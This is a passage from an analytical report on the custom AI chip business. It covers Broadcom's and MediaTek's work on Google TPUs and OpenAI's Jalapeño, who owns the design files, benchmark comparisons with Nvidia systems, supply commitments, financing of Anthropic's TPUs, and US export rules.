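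The comparison is poor evidence that MediaTek is slower. Tan did not say when either project began or what counted as its start. The chips have different architectures, and Google may have wanted the inference chip first. In April, Counterpoint already expected 8t to enter production in late 2026, so its later arrival may have been planned.

The two suppliers also had different jobs. According to Counterpoint Research, Google designed the compute die of 8t itself and MediaTek provided the input/output die, so if 8t was late, Google's die could have been the cause. Tan chose this example for an audience of investors, and he was unlikely to choose a project on which Broadcom came second.

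According to Counterpoint, Google chose this arrangement mainly to pay less for memory, since it now buys the HBM itself and avoids Broadcom's markup. If memory makes up a third of a chip's price, avoiding the markup saves about 4% to 6% of that price. The hypothetical company above would lose money on a saving that small, but a company that spends $30 billion a year on chips would save more than $1 billion.

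Google and MediaTek's next chip, TPU v9, shows the risk of dividing one chip between companies. In October, 格隆汇's *供应链调查：谷歌TPU v9进度略有延迟* (2026) reported that, according to GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu, Core A, one part of the chip, had slipped by about three weeks because of design changes and low yields of the packaging substrate. MediaTek then had to change its own parts, Core B and the input/output section.

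Three weeks is a small delay, but the chip also depends on a new kind of packaging, Intel's EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of through a large interposer. In April, Counterpoint wrote that mass production of what appears to be the same chip, which it calls TPU v8e, would not start until late 2027. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that by November MediaTek was describing the first quarter of 2028 as on track.

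Despite this, Google still plans to share the work on TPU v10 among several companies, as Liu (2026) reported in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*. It has also kept Broadcom as a supplier under their April agreement.

### The dispute over customer-owned tooling

In March 2025, Tan said of Broadcom's customers that "they are excellent in the software, Broadcom is the best in hardware". He argued against customer-owned tooling in March 2026, and in September described Broadcom's circuits, packaging and speed as "very deep moats for any competitor to cross".

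This argument is weaker on circuits. MediaTek supplies the input/output die for 8t, which normally holds the SerDes in a chip of this kind, so Google seems to have found a good enough alternative to Broadcom's best-known circuit. MediaTek also expects more of this work and has raised its target for 2027 to 15% to 20% of the custom chip market (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges*). But because MediaTek is also a supplier, its success shows only that customers can replace Broadcom with another partner.

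Amazon provides better evidence against Tan's view. Its Trainium accelerators come from Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the two best models at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, ran mostly on TPUs and Trainium. Evidently, a company can put its own chip team in charge and produce an accelerator for leading models without Broadcom's full service.

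Amazon, however, began its first custom silicon program in 2013, more than ten years before OpenAI hired a chip team. It has also paid outside firms, including Marvell and Alchip, for parts of the implementation, so Trainium is not a pure case of customer-owned tooling. Amazon does not publish what the work costs or how much time it loses to faults, so outsiders cannot tell whether this approach saves money.

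Tan's argument about speed is more convincing for new customers. OpenAI has Broadcom working on its next two chips as well, and a year's delay could cost it more than several years of Broadcom's margin. But after ten years of TPUs, Google can design a compute die and buy memory itself, and it spends enough that saving a small percentage matters. Google is probably right to bring some of the work in-house and leave the rest with suppliers that compete with each other.

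### OpenAI and Samsung

OpenAI may also be adding Samsung as a partner. At a press conference in Seoul in September 2026, Harrison Kim, general manager of OpenAI Korea, spoke of "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" with Samsung. Kim did not explain what Samsung would do, and Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips*.

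Samsung's role is still not publicly known. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* took the statement to mean that Samsung's foundry would make at least some of OpenAI's processors. That is a natural reading of "joint production", but OpenAI did not say whether it meant Jalapeño or a different chip. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) listed memory, manufacturing and design as possible roles but found none confirmed.

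If Samsung only supplies HBM, the division of design work stays the same. If it manufactures a chip, it takes business from TSMC, and someone has to produce a layout for Samsung's process, with matching SerDes and memory interfaces, which Broadcom could do. Samsung would replace Broadcom's own work only if it won a design contract, and Tan's account of the next two chips, given a week before Kim spoke, makes that unlikely for now.

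OpenAI would have a clear reason to use a second foundry, since TSMC's most advanced capacity is scarce. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung too (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). But Samsung's foundry was also running out of capacity by September (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*).

Lower yield could also cancel out a lower price. If 43% of large dies work at one foundry and 30% at another, the second has to charge about 30% less per wafer to match the first's cost per working die.

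## Who holds the knowledge and who controls the chips

A customer that wants a chip from Broadcom has to reveal much about the models it expects to run two or three years later, because those models determine the memory capacity, the number of links and the size of the arithmetic units. Broadcom receives this information from companies that compete with one another. According to StatementDog, Tan said in September that Broadcom was already developing the TPUs that would meet Google's demand in 2028 and 2029. Broadcom is also working on OpenAI's next two chips.

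The customer can keep much of the remaining knowledge to itself. OpenAI wrote that Jalapeño's advantage over other hardware grew when it ran OpenAI's own frontier models, but published no figures for those models. A customer that writes its own kernels also knows which parts of the chip its software uses well.

Broadcom knows how its SerDes circuits behave on real circuit boards, which layouts overheated, and how many packages of a given size survived assembly. It has these results for all six customers, each of which sees only those for its own chips. TSMC knows why transistors vary and what causes defects on each process. It gives chip designers rules and circuit models but does not share the manufacturing recipe.

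### Who owns the design files

Public documents don't settle who owns a custom chip's design. Broadcom's April filing on Google's TPUs, *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), contains no intellectual property terms. In its quarterly report for the three months to May 3, Broadcom (2026) discussed its patents, trade secrets and licenses but not who owns a customer's RTL, layout or test data. The table is therefore inferred from who does the work.

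| Item | Who has it | Probable use with a new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, simulator, kernels | Customer | Reusable |
| RTL for the computing units | Customer, with a copy at Broadcom | Reusable |
| SerDes and HBM interfaces | Broadcom | Needs a license or a replacement |
| Layout | Broadcom | Mostly has to be redone |
| Yield and test data | Broadcom and the foundry, partly the customer | Depends on the contract |

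Even if the customer owns the layout, it is hard to move to another supplier because it contains Broadcom's circuit blocks and is designed for one manufacturing process. Test data would be more useful to a new supplier, especially one that also uses TSMC, because it shows which parts of a large die fail most often. OpenAI has some data of its own from running Jalapeño in its laboratory.

The companies' descriptions of their work don't reliably show ownership. In its quarterly report, Broadcom described the racks in a June financing deal as based on "custom AI accelerators designed by us", but those racks are for Anthropic and hold Google's TPUs. In June, Tan also spoke of "Broadcom TPU-based compute", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

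A customer that leaves must also keep Broadcom's circuits and trade secrets out of its next chip. Broadcom told investors that it sometimes sues others, including its own customers and suppliers, over its intellectual property. It also earns royalties from licensing, so a former customer might be able to license a circuit it still needs. The customer can take its own architecture and design skills with it, as Google did for TPU 8t.

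### Keeping rivals' plans apart

Broadcom relies on contracts, trade secret law and computer security to protect confidential information. Such a supplier would normally also assign separate teams to rival customers' projects and restrict who can open each customer's files. Broadcom does not describe such measures in the security and intellectual property sections of its quarterly report, so outsiders can't judge how strong they are.

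Broadcom reports that intruders have entered its networks from time to time, though it considers none of these incidents material. It also reports that parts of its proprietary source code have leaked. An intruder who reached the chip design files could learn the plans of several AI companies.

Broadcom has a strong commercial reason to keep its customers' secrets. Its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the spring quarter, and any of them could take their next design elsewhere after a leak.

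General know-how is harder to keep within one project. Suppose Broadcom's engineers learn on one customer's chip how to stop a very large die from warping its package. They will still know this when they design a chip for a rival customer, and such experience is part of what customers pay Broadcom for. Tan described what Broadcom offers them as "shared technology". Each customer benefits from what Broadcom learned on earlier chips and also helps to improve its competitors' chips.

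### What Jalapeño's tests show about architecture

Control of an AI chip includes at least four powers: to decide what the chip does well, to decide how many the factory makes, to decide who receives them, and to stop supply. The customer mostly decides what the chip does well because it chooses the architecture. Jalapeño's published results give some idea of how much that choice matters.

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how a system serves complete requests. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. OpenAI divided throughput by each accelerator's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the newer GB300. In the table, Jalapeño's result comes first in each pair.

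| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Lowest time for a full response | Shortest time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 0.69 ms / 1.87 ms |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 1.43 ms / 5.90 ms |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 1.44 ms / 5.48 ms |

OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño produced about 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1, but that ratio applies at the GB300's fastest setting. An accelerator can serve many users slowly or a few users fast. At its fastest, the GB300 produced 169 tokens a second for each user but only 118 tokens a second per kilowatt in total. Jalapeño was well within its range at that speed and produced 12,258 per kilowatt. Few operators would run the GB300 so close to its limit.

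The GB300 still does more work per package. On DeepSeek R1 the peak figures give

19,641 × 0.7 kW ≈ 13,700 tokens per second for Jalapeño

11,781 × 1.4 kW ≈ 16,500 tokens per second for the GB300

That is a 20% lead for Nvidia, and the same calculation for Kimi K2.5 gives 30%. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* put the lead at 20% to 25%.

Rated power excludes cooling and the rest of the rack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* gave all-in figures of 1.18 kilowatts for each Jalapeño and 2.55 for each GB300, and reported that these figures narrow Jalapeño's lead. If throughput were unchanged, they would widen the lead slightly, from 1.7 to 1.8 times on DeepSeek R1, so something else in the comparison must also have changed. This may be multi-token prediction, in which the system drafts several tokens at once and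 then checks them. Jalapeño ran without it, and its peak lead falls to about 1.5 times against a GB300 that uses it.

SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the answers to a set of mathematics problems were as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run the full suite or see results from its newer test of long, multi-step agent work. It considered Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses HBM4, as Jalapeño does, and was already starting to ship. SemiAnalysis had put Rubin at 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt in an earlier analysis of Nvidia's launch claims.

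Higher memory bandwidth explains part of Jalapeño's speed. Jalapeño has about 15.4 terabytes per second, 1.9 times the GB300's roughly 8. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 took 4.1 times as long between tokens. The remaining difference could come from OpenAI's decision to keep data close to each core, from the number of chips working on each request, or from software.

The tests can't show how much of Jalapeño's low power use comes from OpenAI's architecture, which moves less data, and how much comes from Broadcom's layout or TSMC's transistors, because only one implementation of the design exists. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of Broadcom's layout would require a second supplier to lay out the same RTL on the same process.

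The effect of software is easier to isolate. In OpenAI's tests on the same chip, kernels written by its AI models ran selected blocks of GPT-OSS 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than kernels written by human experts. A customer can therefore keep improving its chip's performance after Broadcom has delivered it.

### Setting how many chips the factory makes

The customer forecasts how many chips it needs, and Broadcom has to order wafers, memory and substrates based on that forecast long before anyone pays for a finished chip. At the beginning of May, Broadcom had $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for inventory, with $55.2 billion due in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028.

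This gives some substance to Tan's claim to have secured enough supply. If Broadcom's AI products had the same 67% gross margin as its whole semiconductor business, the $345 billion of AI revenue forecast for those two years would cost

$345 billion × 0.33 ≈ $114 billion

XPUs probably have a lower margin and so cost Broadcom more per dollar of revenue, and some of the commitments may cover other products. Still, Broadcom has committed to spending roughly what its forecast requires.

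Broadcom's suppliers may have promised less in return. TSMC made about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers in the six months to May 3. Broadcom says it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its manufacturers, and that TSMC could favor other customers or reduce deliveries "on short notice". Broadcom's customers may also buy less than it expected, sometimes under price schedules that apply regardless of volume.

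Broadcom then must divide scarce supply among its own customers, and Tan said that demand exceeded the forecast for 2027. Once TSMC has printed Jalapeño's pattern on a wafer, Google cannot use that wafer. Before then, Broadcom may be able to move memory, substrates or a place in the factory's schedule from one customer to another. Broadcom therefore has the most influence over the number of chips each customer receives months before delivery, when outsiders can see very little of that influence.

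### Who receives the chips

Only OpenAI has an obvious use for Jalapeño. Broadcom warned investors that it may be unable to resell some products because of their "custom nature". SemiAnalysis considers Jalapeño a general inference chip. The chip runs models from other companies, but another buyer would still need software for it.

Google's TPUs already have more than one user, so it matters more who decides where they go. Broadcom described the April expansion of Anthropic's supply as an agreement among Google, Anthropic and itself. Google therefore took part in the decision to supply a competitor, but whether it has the right to refuse future orders is not public.

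How the chips reach Anthropic is not entirely clear either. Tom's Hardware attributed the gigawatt that Anthropic is getting in 2026 to an agreement with Google Cloud, while Tan told investors that Broadcom was providing it. The April filing describes the 3.5 gigawatts that come through Broadcom as only part of the TPU capacity that Anthropic has committed to. Anthropic may therefore have two ways to get TPUs, which would help if it had a dispute with one supplier, though both depend on Google's architecture.

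Anthropic can't redesign TPU 8i, but it plans to take 5 gigawatts in a year, so it can ask for changes in later generations. It can also threaten to move work to Trainium or Nvidia GPUs. A five-year lease weakens that threat, because Anthropic would have to keep paying for TPUs it no longer wanted.

### The financing platform

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Tan in September how much say AI labs have in choosing their chips when cloud companies and lenders pay for the data centers. Tan replied that four of the six XPU customers could finance themselves, and that Broadcom was arranging financing for the other two, Anthropic and OpenAI.

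Broadcom does this through the AI XPV Platform, which it set up in June with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Apollo (2026) announced that the platform should support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, using Broadcom's XPUs and networking. A lab that needs this money therefore has to take Broadcom's hardware.

The first deal, worth $35 billion, pays for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. An Apollo business set up a separate company that buys the chips with borrowed money and equity, then leases them to Anthropic. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, described three kinds of notes:

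| Notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the A2 notes paid the same rate as the B notes, interest would be about $660 million a year higher (2.75% of $24 billion). Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because A2 investors also have a senior claim.

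If Anthropic stops paying, the chips are sold first, and Broadcom owes the A1 and A2 investors whatever the sale doesn't cover. Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. Its exposure grows as racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic makes payments over five years. Thuener called such guarantees "modest" and low risk, though $29 billion is more than the $24 billion in cash Broadcom held in early August.

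The guarantee would probably cost Broadcom most when it could least recover the money, because Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI falls, which would also make used TPUs worth less. An analyst asked whether each later gigawatt would carry a similar guarantee, which would come to about $580 billion for 20 gigawatts. Thuener would not give a general figure because the terms of each deal will differ.

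The deal could also let Broadcom decide who uses the chips, since it can take over the lease or have the racks sold after a default. Nothing in Broadcom's description of the guarantee gives it a say in how Anthropic uses the chips while the payments continue. Anthropic gains some influence over Broadcom, which now has billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's survival.

Broadcom's role has already grown beyond guarantees. Thuener said in September that outside investors would finance the chips "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves", but Broadcom is lending up to $42 billion, according to KSL's report on Anthropic's prospectus.

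### Stopping supply and the export rules

TSMC can stop supply by not making wafers, and Broadcom can stop it by not ordering or delivering them. A deliberate refusal could be very expensive for Broadcom, because its customer contracts may require it to pay damages if it fails to meet their terms, and its potential liability to some of its largest customers is unlimited.

The US government can halt deliveries of the chips. Broadcom warned that it might have to suspend sales to a customer, or purchases from a supplier, that became subject to export restrictions or that the government designated a "supply chain risk".

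The Export Administration Regulations require a license to send China the most powerful AI chips or the technology for developing them. The rules can also cover chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American equipment and software. A customer may need a license to send restricted design files to China, Broadcom may need one to sell the chip, and TSMC may need one to manufacture it.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department gave foundries a larger role in enforcement by requiring them to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometer-class or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. A foundry could set aside that presumption if the designer was on an approved list, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Broadcom was on the original list, which could help a customer with no record in chip design,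 as long as Broadcom counts as the designer.

The export limits matter less for chips that stay in the United States. Anthropic (2026) said the vast majority of its new TPU capacity would be there.

American export limits matter much more for a Chinese customer. In June 2024, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was developing a 5-nanometer AI processor with Broadcom. TSMC was to manufacture the chip, which was meant to comply with the limits. The U.S. government caps the performance of such a chip before the customer chooses an architecture. On the September call, Tan did not name two of Broadcom's six XPU customers, so the call did not reveal whether ByteDance is one of them.
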